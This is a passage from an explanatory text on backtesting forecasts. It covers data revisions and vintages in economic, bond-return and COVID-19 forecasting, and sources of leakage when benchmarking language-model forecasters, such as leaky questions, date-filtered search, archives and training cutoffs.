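| May 1977 | 5.2 | −1.8 |
| August 1977 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| February 1981 | 9.6 | +2.6 |
| February 1986 | 5.6 | −1.4 |
| May 2000 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The forecast was too high, too low or nearly right, depending on the target vintage. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, compares the versions that economists use and concludes that no single choice is correct. There are four main options:

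- An early release is the figure that people acted on at the time. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue that early figures are the ones most likely to affect the decisions of households and businesses. Several well-known studies use the third monthly estimate of GDP, which comes out about three months after the quarter ends.
- The value after a fixed delay, such as a year, includes fuller source data and treats all forecasts alike. But a change of definition will sometimes fall within the delay.
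- The last vintage before a redefinition scores forecasters on the quantity they were trying to predict. As Croushore points out, nobody forecasting in 1971 could have known that GDP would include intellectual property products from 2013. The amount of revision varies, however, because some quarters have several years to be revised before the redefinition and others only a few weeks. Forecasts that reach past the redefinition have no outcome at all, which cost Stark and Croushore 20 of their 132 forecasts.
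- The latest vintage is the best choice if each revision brings the figures closer to the truth. Its drawbacks are that it includes every redefinition since the forecast, and that someone who repeats the study in five years will get different scores.

The choice of vintage to score against can determine whether forecasters seem biased. Croushore examined forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of output in the current quarter, taken from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1971 and 2023. Measured against an early release, the forecasts were too low by an average of 0.05 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They were too low by 0.2 points against the first annual revision or the last vintage before a redefinition, and by 1.2 points against the latest vintage. The profit share ranged only from about 4% to 12%, so 1.2 points is a large bias.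 Most of it comes from revisions that the forecasters probably could not have predicted.

Whatever the target, the researcher should calculate a growth rate from two figures in the same vintage. If the figures come from different vintages and the agency changed its base year in between, the growth rate will show a jump that never happened.

### An experiment in which finalised data did not help

Croushore and Stark used a simple model called an AR(4), which predicts growth from growth in the previous four quarters. These are its root-mean-squared errors, in percentage points, for average growth over the following year:

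| Target vintage | With real-time data | With finalised data |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| One year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last before a comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The expected look-ahead bias did not appear. Finalised data should have made the model look better than it was, especially in the top row, where its inputs came from the same vintage as the outcomes. Instead, they made it look very slightly worse in all three rows, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (The rows cover somewhat different sets of forecasts, so comparisons between rows are only approximate.)

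The errors of the two runs differed more over shorter periods than on average, and could be around 0.2 points apart in individual five-year spans. For forecasts one quarter ahead in 1970–74, scored against the August 1999 vintage, the error was 4.39 with real-time data and 4.86 with finalised data. Forecasts made with finalised data were more accurate in the second half of the 1970s. Researchers often have only about five years of forecasts to evaluate, so revisions could easily change which of two models seems more accurate.

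Single forecasts varied even more. Stark and Croushore repeatedly forecast growth in the fourth quarter of 1975 using data up to the third quarter, each time from a different vintage. The forecasts ranged from 4.9% to 10.7%.

They explain with a simpler model why such differences need not affect average accuracy. Suppose the forecast depends on the last two values through fixed coefficients φ₁ and φ₂. When those values are revised, the forecast changes by

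φ₁ × (revision to the last value) + φ₂ × (revision to the value before it).

Output growth is not very persistent, so its coefficients are small and only part of each revision reaches the forecast. The forecasts are also inaccurate for other reasons. Imagine a model whose error would be 2.4 points even with perfect data. If a typical revision is one point and the coefficient is 0.3, revisions add an error of about 0.3 points. Provided the two errors are unrelated, the total is

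√(2.4² + 0.3²) ≈ 2.42,

which is almost no change. For a persistent series that is easier to forecast, with a coefficient of 0.9 and an error of 1.2 points, the same revisions matter much more:

√(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5.

Inflation is such a series, and its forecasts did show the bias. For forecasts one quarter ahead between 1965 and 1999, Stark and Croushore found an error of 1.35 points with finalised data and 1.73 with real-time data. These errors are not directly comparable, because they scored the first run against the latest vintage and the second against the last vintage before a redefinition. But when both runs had the same target, finalised data still gave lower errors in every subperiod.

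They illustrate the danger with an invented analyst, Frank Forecaster, who reads that an unnamed model had errors of 4.85 points for output growth and 1.90 for inflation in 1975–79. He tests his own AR(4) model on finalised data for the same years, gets 4.36 and 1.53, and concludes that his is better. Then he learns that the unnamed model was also an AR(4), run on real-time data.

The effect can also be large when someone has chosen the inputs with hindsight. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch of the US index of leading indicators, which is meant to signal where the economy is heading. The index predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it appeared to with revised data, partly because its compilers had picked components after seeing which had worked.

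### Bond returns and revisions that came too late

Finalised data can also make investors seem to have overlooked useful information. Several studies had found that economic statistics helped predict returns on US Treasury bonds, even after accounting for the information in bond yields. This was puzzling, because investors could have used the same statistics and bid the predictable profit away. In *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror*, Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2012) tested whether the explanation was that investors did not yet have those numbers.

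They collected 68 monthly series on production, jobs, housing, prices and other subjects, with a record of what was available each month from March 1982. On average, a series came out 13 days after the end of the month it described. They condensed the series into one *factor*, a weighted combination that captures as much of their common movement as possible. They used it to predict how much more an investor would earn by holding a two-year or five-year Treasury note for a year than by holding a one-year Treasury.

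In the backtest, they made a forecast every month from January 1995, re-estimating the factor and the model each time. The comparison model used only two differences between bond yields. The table shows how the mean squared error changed when they added each kind of information:

| Added to the yield model | Two-year note | Five-year note |
|---|---|---|
| Factor from finalised data | −13% | −11% |
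| Factor from real-time data | −2% | −2% |
| Only revisions made more than a year after first publication | −9% | −8% |
| Factor from real-time data and a factor from survey forecasts | −8% | +3% |

Most of the gain disappeared with real-time data, although the 2% that remained was statistically significant. The third row shows that most of the apparent gain could come from revisions published after the year was over, too late for any investor to trade on. Ghysels and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. If bond returns over the year are related to investors' errors in judging the economy, finalised data will seem to have predicted the returns because they correct those errors.

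They also propose a test that needs no backtest. The researcher splits each finalised value into three parts (the figure available at the time, the change due to the publication delay, and the later revisions) and gives each part its own coefficient. If investors had known the finalised value, the three coefficients would be equal. The test clearly rejected equality for both notes.

Investors also read forecasts. In the last row of the table, adding an average of professional forecasts recovered more than half of the lost gain for the two-year note but made the five-year predictions worse. Real-time official statistics can therefore understate what investors knew, just as a payroll vintage leaves out a preliminary benchmark that the bureau has already announced.

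### COVID-19 forecasts for 306 regions

In epidemiology, revisions can change which input looks useful. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (2021), McDonald, Bien and colleagues forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions, from June to December 2020. Their basic model used the latest case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They then added each of five other signals separately: three from medical insurance claims, one from a symptom survey and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

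For each forecast date, they fitted the model to the latest 21 days of data from all 306 regions, using the versions in Delphi's archive on that date. That gave 306 × 21 = 6,426 training cases. The newest insurance data were typically three to five days old, the survey data two days old and the case counts one day old.

Each forecast consisted of a median and three intervals, which should contain the outcome 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. To score them, McDonald and colleagues used the *weighted interval score*, in which lower is better. An interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α contributes

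α × (u − l) + 2 × (distance from y to the interval).

An 80% interval from 10 to 20 cases has α = 0.2. If the outcome is 15, the interval contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the score, and if the outcome is 23, it contributes 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. The score therefore penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome. The median counts as an interval of zero width.

McDonald and colleagues also predicted *hotspots*, regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. They scored these predictions by how well the model ranked hotspots above other regions.

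They then repeated both exercises with finalised data, and accuracy looked up to 10% better. This error is large compared with the differences they were trying to measure. With real-time data, even the best models scored only about 20% better than a baseline that assumed no change, and about 10% better at the longest horizons.

The ranking of signals also changed. Two of the insurance signals, the doctors' visits series from the Pennsylvania example and one from Change Healthcare, measured the same thing using claims from different companies. With finalised data, both clearly improved on the basic model's forecasts of case rates, by about the same amount. With real-time data, the first still helped, but the Change Healthcare signal gave almost no improvement because its backfill was more severe. A health department relying on the finalised results might have paid for either one. For predicting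 hotspots, the Change Healthcare signal remained useful even in real time.

McDonald and colleagues made one exception to their rule, for Google's search data. They used finalised values for the whole period and assumed no delay, although Google began publishing the data only in early September 2020, and for the rest of the year the data were at least a week old when they came out. They argue that search counts have no reason to change after publication and that Google could have published them sooner. This is reasonable for judging what search data could offer, but it does not show what a forecaster could have achieved in 2020. The exception matters because the Google signal was the only one that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, when forecasts are most needed.

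*Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, a study of German GDP, found that finalised data made very little difference to the relative performance of models based on different indicators. But when the researchers looked for the best combination of indicators, finalised data could understate the value of surveys. A likely reason is that agencies revise figures for production and orders, while survey answers mostly stay as they are, so only the official figures include information that wasn't available at the time.

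### What to train the model on

A researcher who avoids leakage still has to choose which versions of past data to train on. The loop at the start of this section fits the model to the full vintage of each forecast date, as most professional forecasters do. Koenig and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake. In such a vintage, figures from ten years ago have been revised many times, while last month's figure has not been revised at all. The model is therefore fitted mostly to revised figures, even though its forecast depends on the newest, unrevised ones.

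A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose a forecaster predicts output growth from one indicator, and these are the past quarters, in per cent:

| Quarter | Output growth | Indicator, first release | Indicator, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

In the revised figures, output growth always equals the indicator, so a model fitted to them has the rule

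growth = indicator.

The first releases contain noise, and the best-fitting line through them is flatter:

growth = 1 + 0.5 × indicator.

The first release of the indicator for a new quarter is 4. The first rule predicts growth of 4% and the second predicts 3%. The second is the better guess, because a first release of 4 is probably too high, and the last time it was 4, output grew by 3%. Applied to the first releases of all four quarters, the first rule has a root-mean-squared error of 1 and the second has an error of 0.71. The relationship in the revised data is real, but forecasters can't use it on the day of the forecast because they don't have the revised figure yet.

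Koenig and colleagues recommend that each training case contain the inputs as they were known on its own date, including any revisions published by then. This requires an as-of join instead of a single as-of query.

For the outcomes in the training data, they recommend first releases, even if the forecaster ultimately wants to predict revised growth. Let ω be the part of first-release growth that the indicators cannot explain, and ν the later revision. If the revision is news, in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense, it is unrelated to anything known earlier, so

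Var(ω + ν) = Var(ω) + Var(ν).

Training on revised outcomes adds the variance of ν, which the model cannot explain, and makes the estimated coefficients less precise. Leaving ν out helps most in small samples. For a model with one indicator and revisions about as large as those in US GDP, Koenig and colleagues calculate that doing so reduces the expected variance of forecast errors by 6.5% with 20 quarters of training data but by only 0.7% with 200.

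They tested the alternatives by forecasting US output growth in each quarter from 1990 to 1997, before the first official estimate came out. The inputs were monthly changes in employment, industrial production and retail sales. They scored every forecast against the vintage of January 1999:

| Outcomes in the training data | Inputs in the training data | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| First releases | As known at each past date | 1.40 |
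| First releases | First releases only | 1.59 |
| Vintage of the forecast date | As known at each past date | 1.62 |
| Vintage of the forecast date | Vintage of the forecast date | 1.71 |
| Finalised data | Finalised data | 1.86 |

The recommended method, in the top row, was also slightly more accurate than the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, which had an error of 1.48. With 32 quarters, that difference could easily be due to chance. The first four rows are free of leakage, so the differences between them reflect how well each method works. The bottom row has leakage, because the model also received finalised inputs when it made its forecasts, yet it had the largest error. A researcher who tested this model only on finalised data would have thought it worse than the professionals, and might have given up on it.

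The advice about outcomes depends on revisions being unpredictable. Koenig and colleagues tested this for GDP, using the first estimate and the three indicators, and narrowly failed to reject unpredictability at the 5% level. Redefinitions also cause trouble, because first releases from before and after a change such as chain weighting measure different things. Koenig and colleagues suggest testing whether the relationship shifted at that point and adjusting the model if it did.

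### Correcting forecasts and predicting revisions

If past forecasts were too low on average, it seems natural to raise the next one by the average past error. Croushore tried this on the survey forecasts of corporate profits, estimating the bias from the previous five or ten years and using only information available at each date. To calculate past errors, he tried three versions of the outcomes: the newest figures at that date, the last figures before each redefinition, and early releases. The table gives the error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals, so a number above 1 means that the correction did harm:

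| Past outcomes used to estimate the bias | Years of errors | Scored against an early release | Scored against the latest vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest figures at each date | 5 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Newest figures at each date | 10 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| Last before each redefinition | 5 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Last before each redefinition | 10 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Early releases | 5 | 1.05 | – |
| Early releases | 10 | 1.03 | – |

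Every version of the correction made the forecasts worse when they were scored against an early release, by as much as 39%. Croushore attributes this to the bias changing over time, which made an average of past errors a poor guide to the next one. In the first four rows, the correction aimed at revised figures while the score used early ones, which probably made the results worse. Applying only half the correction, or applying it only when a statistical test detected bias, did less harm but still did not improve the forecasts.

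The largest improvement, nearly 7%, came with using ten years of errors and scoring against the latest vintage. Croushore suggests, though this is still untested, that early profit figures may not be the best possible forecasts of later ones, which would make some of the revisions predictable.

Other researchers model the revisions directly. Croushore describes work published between 2012 and 2022 in which Kishor and Koenig treat lightly revised data and heavily revised data as following different patterns. They used information about revisions to improve on professional forecasts of output growth, employment growth and inflation in real time. Redefinitions are harder to model this way because they happen only every few years and each one changes something different.

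Backfill is more regular. McDonald and colleagues expected adjusting for it to help their insurance signals in particular, but left this for later work. In a backtest, the estimate of a typical revision is itself an input, so it too must come from data available on the forecast date. Delphi's doctors' visits series keeps changing for about 73 days, so on 1 October the full size of a revision is known only for values dated 20 July or earlier. A researcher who calculates the average revision from the whole archive gives the model revisions that Delphi had not yet published on the forecast date.

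## Questions and documents as they stood on a past date

The backtests in the last section replayed tables of numbers. *Language models*, the programs behind chatbots, can also forecast from text, which lets them predict one-off events such as elections and strikes. To backtest a model, researchers usually pick a yes-or-no question whose answer they already know and a past forecast date. They give the model a search tool that should return only documents from before that date, and ask it for a probability.

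The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average over all questions of

(p − y)²,

where p is the model's probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Information from after the forecast date can enter a forecast through the questions or the documents, as well as through the model's training data. The questions and documents therefore both need a record of how they stood on that date.

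### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest question can leak its own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question had resolved to "no" by 2025, so a backtest built that year could include it. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

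Selecting resolved questions also skews the sample for a model that makes no such deduction. Imagine 1,000 questions from January 2024, each asking whether some event will happen by the end of 2030. Suppose 100 of the events happen by the end of 2026 and another 200 happen later. A researcher who collects the resolved questions at the end of 2026 gets 100 questions, and the answer to every one is yes. A forecaster who sensibly gave each event a 30% chance scores

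(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49,

which is much worse than guessing 50%. Over all 1,000 questions, the same forecasts would have scored 0.21.

Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published data sets. At least 3.8% of the questions in a set that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024 had resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting. One question in that set was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a data set from 2025, were trivial for the same reason.

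Their remedy is to keep a question only if the researcher could have verified every possible answer by the date of the test. In practice, the researcher selects questions by deadline, regardless of whether they have resolved. This rule leaves fewer questions, most of them short-range. None of the 1,000 invented questions, for example, would qualify before the end of 2030. To apply the rule, a researcher needs a record of each question's opening date, deadline and wording at the time.

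Recent benchmarks still break this rule. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABENCH, a set of 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. All had settled by 17 September, but their deadlines run to the end of December. The questions with deadlines after 17 September can be in the set only because they settled early.

### Questions written after the event

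Ready-made questions are scarce, so some researchers have language models write them from news articles published after the forecast date. But the news mostly reports things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a data set built this way, asks whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the detail suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the data set consists of such questions, though they call this judgement subjective.

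DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, was trained on earlier questions and tested on later ones without any documents, to measure how much the wording alone reveals. It answered over 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, but only 55% of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% from Manifold. A model from 2021 can't contain information about events in 2024, so it must have learned wording patterns that tend to go with each answer.

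Questions written from news also suffer from survivorship bias, because fewer articles mention a company after it has closed.

Some researchers balance the answers by adding altered copies of each question with the opposite answer, but the questions remain oddly specific. FABENCH instead takes many of its questions from release calendars published before the forecast date and sets their thresholds by a fixed rule. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. This wording also specifies which vintage of the data counts, so later revisions cannot change the answer. Even so, people who could see the outcomes wrote some of the FABENCH questions.

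Writing the questions before the outcomes exist avoids the problem. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and, several months later, to resolve them. The drawbacks are that researchers have to plan the question set in advance and wait for the outcomes.

The choice of questions can also depend on the documents. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past markets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and let the models search old posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers kept only markets for which an automated check found strong evidence on Reddit for the side that later won. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179. Wang and colleagues point out that this selection favours questions the archive already answers. The gain would probably be smaller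 on questions chosen without looking at the outcome.

### Why a date filter on a search engine is not enough

Google and other search engines let users ask for pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describe four ways in which such pages can contain later information:

- Someone updates a page that keeps its old date. For a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a database first published in 2017. It listed launches up to 2023.
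- An old article has new material around it. For the same question, an article from 2016 came with a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- The page gives the wrong date. One page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 mentions no war, which suggests the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

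Even if a search returns only old, unaltered pages, it can leak to a model which topics later became important, because today's search engine selects and ranks those pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. One prominent result explained how the Electoral College works, which would have been an unlikely match for that date before a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

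Later events probably caused these rankings, though Paleka and colleagues can't prove it. When results were restricted to before 2022, a search for "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, but a search for "June 18" returned nothing about Waterloo, although the battle took place on that date.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often pages leak. They took resolved questions from Metaculus, set the date filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then judged each page:

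| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

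Leaks build up because a forecaster reads many pages. If a share r of pages gives the answer and pages are independent, the chance of finding at least one among n pages is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With 100 pages, a share of only 0.5% is enough for a 39% chance.

El Lahib and colleagues also had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer, so the effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller.

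Pages had more time to change for older questions. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. But very recent questions can leak badly too. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded search results for prediction-market questions that were open in September 2026. After the questions had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them with each search service's date filter switched on:

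| Search results | Questions whose results all but gave the answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row consists of either facts that were already public or false alarms by the model that judged the pages. Two of the three improvements were statistically significant, but the one with Serper, which returns Google's results, was not. Only 37% of documents in the recorded collection had a date, so a filter that rejects undated pages would discard most of the evidence. Exa's filter let undated pages through.

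A leaked page affects a forecast only if the model uses it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits a model's reasoning into separate claims and estimates how much each one moved the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training had ended, leaked claims accounted for 17% to 19% of the total influence when the models used date-filtered search, and less than 1% when they didn't search.

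### What filtering removes

Many researchers keep the live search engine and add checks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: the search engine's date filter, a language model that looks for leaks in the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that publish the answers. Such checks can help a lot. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a program that checked every claim and replaced those that came too late reduced the influence of leaked claims to about 3% to 4%.

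But filtering can distort the score even when it removes every leak. Suppose a web page predicted in May that a rocket would launch in June, and its owner later added that the launch had been delayed until autumn. A filter will remove the whole page, including the original prediction, which a forecaster in May would have read and might have believed. Paleka and colleagues warn that losing such misleading evidence makes a forecaster look better than it is.

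A filter with access to the answer can have the opposite effect and withhold information that forecasters could have used at the time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) presents a system whose filter uses both the question and its outcome. Wang and colleagues report that it withheld a forecast of award nominations that had appeared two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

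FABENCH's filter is a language model that is given the page and the forecast date but not the question. It withheld 16% of the pages it reviewed. It rejects any page whose timing it can't establish, so some legitimate evidence is lost. The reviews cost about $1,200 in total. When Wang and colleagues repeated 3,087 of them with a more thorough setting, they found 14 pages that had passed despite containing information from after the forecast date.

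That is only 0.5%, but one of the models they tested triggered about 250 page reviews per question. At that rate, about one leaking page would get through per question, though it might be unrelated to the answer.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the strictest approach, excluding news feeds and the open web. This prevents leaks through search but also removes news that an investor would have read.

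### Collections frozen before the outcome

Web pages saved while a question is still open can't include later edits or sidebars. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark in *Bench to the Future* with tens of thousands of saved web pages for each question. Their company, FutureSearch, has since produced two larger editions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had written in advance for the second of these, with about 10,100 pages for each question.

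Because every model can search the same pages, researchers can detect small differences between models. In the second edition, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143 and GPT-5.4 0.151. On FutureSearch's leaderboard for the third edition, which covers questions from late April and May 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.120 and GPT-6 Astra 0.135. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several forecasts, leads with 0.116. The editions have different questions, so differences in scores between them do not measure progress.

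A question set can change within a single edition. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the third edition as having 1,907 questions, 392 of them numeric. FutureSearch's leaderboard now shows 2,386 questions, 371 of them numeric, so the company has evidently removed or reclassified some numeric questions as well as adding others. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore identify the version of the question set.

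Search results can reflect the present even when the pages themselves are frozen. FutureSearch's tool sends each query to Google as it is today, then discards any result that is not in the saved collection. The remaining pages keep Google's current order, so the problem with "wuhan" remains. Any saved page that Google no longer returns for a query will also be missing.

The other drawback is that an agent can read only what someone saved. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% every time. They could not tell whether the collection lacked the crucial page, the model judged badly or the outcome was unlikely.

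ForecastGym also preserves the ranking of search results. Every two days, its software saved what four search services returned for 150 open questions. Models later read those results in order, but they can't run their own searches. The second edition of Bench to the Future suggests that this restriction matters more for some models than for others. When Liptay and colleagues replaced the models' own research with prepared summaries, Claude Opus 4.6's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed about the same.

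The record of a forecast should also include the search service. In ForecastGym, changing the service altered one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four main models.

### News collections and web archives

A document collection that was not built around particular questions can be used for any forecast date it covers. *FutureSim* (2026) replays dated news articles day by day and asks models 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. This avoids the need for a search engine, but because the questions come from news articles, it has to deal with the bias of questions written after the events.

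FABENCH has an archive of about 20 million news pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. It selects pages by the date they were copied and ignores the date printed on them. This uses a transaction time in place of an availability time, which is cautious because the copy date can be later than the date the page appeared, but not earlier. The ranking uses only word statistics from pages copied before the forecast date, so later events can't affect it.

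Searching only the archive was safer and still gave about four fifths of the improvement that models gained from the archive and the filtered web together. The archive did worse on technology, health and culture, probably because the decisive facts were often on the websites of companies and regulators.

FABENCH also includes old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles, which are easy to obtain because Wikipedia keeps every revision with a timestamp. The text of each article predates the forecast date, but the selection of articles does not, because it depended on the questions and their sources.

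A similar leak may affect the Reddit archive in *Hindcast*. Its search tool checks that each post is older than the forecast date, but Ye and colleagues had already removed posts with fewer than three comments or a low score from readers. A new post has no comments, so these counts were taken some time after posting, and for the newest posts perhaps after the forecast date.

General web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, store dated copies of many more kinds of page. They solve the problem of edits only for pages they copied at a useful time. A forecaster also needs to find the page's address, and if today's search engine supplies it, later events again influence which pages are found. El Lahib and colleagues suggest testing this remedy but did not test it.

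The choice of method may affect whether models seem as good as betting markets. In ForecastGym, all the models were less accurate than market prices, which scored 0.176 against 0.208 for the best model (lower is better). In FABENCH, six of the eight models did about as well as the market on 54 questions. FABENCH's models could research freely, which may have helped them. Its markets may also have been easier to match, as half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 each in bets.

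### Tests on questions that are still open

A live test doesn't require reconstructing the past. For example, ForecastBench, designed by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, accepts forecasts only on questions that are still unresolved, so models may search the current web. It updates a public leaderboard as the questions resolve.

Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series by filling in templates. One template produces questions about whether a country will have more violent events of some kind over 30 days than its recent average. In a table of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half come from a single database of armed conflict, so a high score may reflect skill at predicting a few kinds of series. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also questions the relevance of some topics, such as chess players' ratings.

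A model with web access can also look up the current price of a market question and repeat it, which would match the human forecasters without showing any skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues recommend giving models the price and measuring how much they improve on it, while FABENCH and ForecastGym try to hide the price.

When ForecastBench began in 2024, the best models were less accurate than *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. FutureSearch has since reported that its program scored higher than the third-placed human in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a live tournament in which people and programs answered the same questions.

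The main drawback of a live test is that it's slow. A researcher who changes a model's instructions may wait months to learn whether the change helped, and by then the questions are different, so the new score isn't directly comparable with the old one. FutureSearch says this pushes developers to release whatever looked good in development and check how it does on the leaderboard later.

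## Language models whose training data run past the forecast date

Even if a researcher backtests a language model with every precaution in the last section, the model's training data may still contain the answers, because some of that text was written after the forecast date.

An as-of query cannot remove what a language model learned from text written after the forecast date. Such a query can leave out a late value because that value has its own row and date. Training, however, adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little for each passage of text. No weight belongs to a single passage or date, so nobody can recover the weights as they stood in June 2024 unless the developer saved a copy then.

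### Stated cutoffs and release dates

The simplest precaution is to test a model only on events after its *training cutoff*, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data include nothing later. The date may apply only to the main stage of training, and the user ratings used to refine the model afterwards can be more recent. Some developers state no cutoff.

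One example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no record of such a meeting. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. This does not prove a later cutoff, because newspaper reports in October had discussed a possible visit and the date could have been a guess.

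The company hosting a model can also add information from after the model's training cutoff to its system prompt. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The release date is a safer bound, because the weights cannot reflect text written after the developer finished them. This holds as long as the developer changes neither the weights nor the instructions after release. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead leaving a few months after the stated cutoff, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that this may be little earlier than the release date. Both rules leave few questions for testing a new model. By early December, a model released in November 2026 could be tested on only a few weeks of events.

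### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot measure leakage

Researchers who also want to use older questions often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can indicate leakage where there is none.

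They collected 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's archive, each with a forecast c that the crowd had made before the outcome. They scored a model's forecast p against the outcome y by how much it improved on the crowd's Brier score:

(c − y)² − (p − y)².

They kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated training cutoff, so none of the five leading models could have memorised the answers. They then split each model's questions at the median date and compared its performance on the older and newer halves. Four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check for memorisation would have wrongly flagged them.

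The likely reason is that a model's training text legitimately includes more recent information about events near its cutoff. The text may stop a month before one event but a year before another. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to questions from the same few months of 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This also supports the stated cutoffs, since a model with much later training data should have stood out. That support is useful because the 30-day margin is shorter than Paleka and colleagues recommend.

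Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can never settle the matter. Let m be a model's measured Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, m₀ the score it would have had without leaked information, and L the improvement due to leakage. Then

m = m₀ − L,

where L is at least zero before the cutoff and exactly zero after it. The backtest reveals only m. For any number t from 0 to 1, the values

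m₀ = m + t(1 − m) and L = t(1 − m)

are consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. The inflation L could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 − m. Adding questions measures m more precisely but does not narrow this range. Their full proof lets each quantity vary with the date and difficulty of the question, and the argument is the same.

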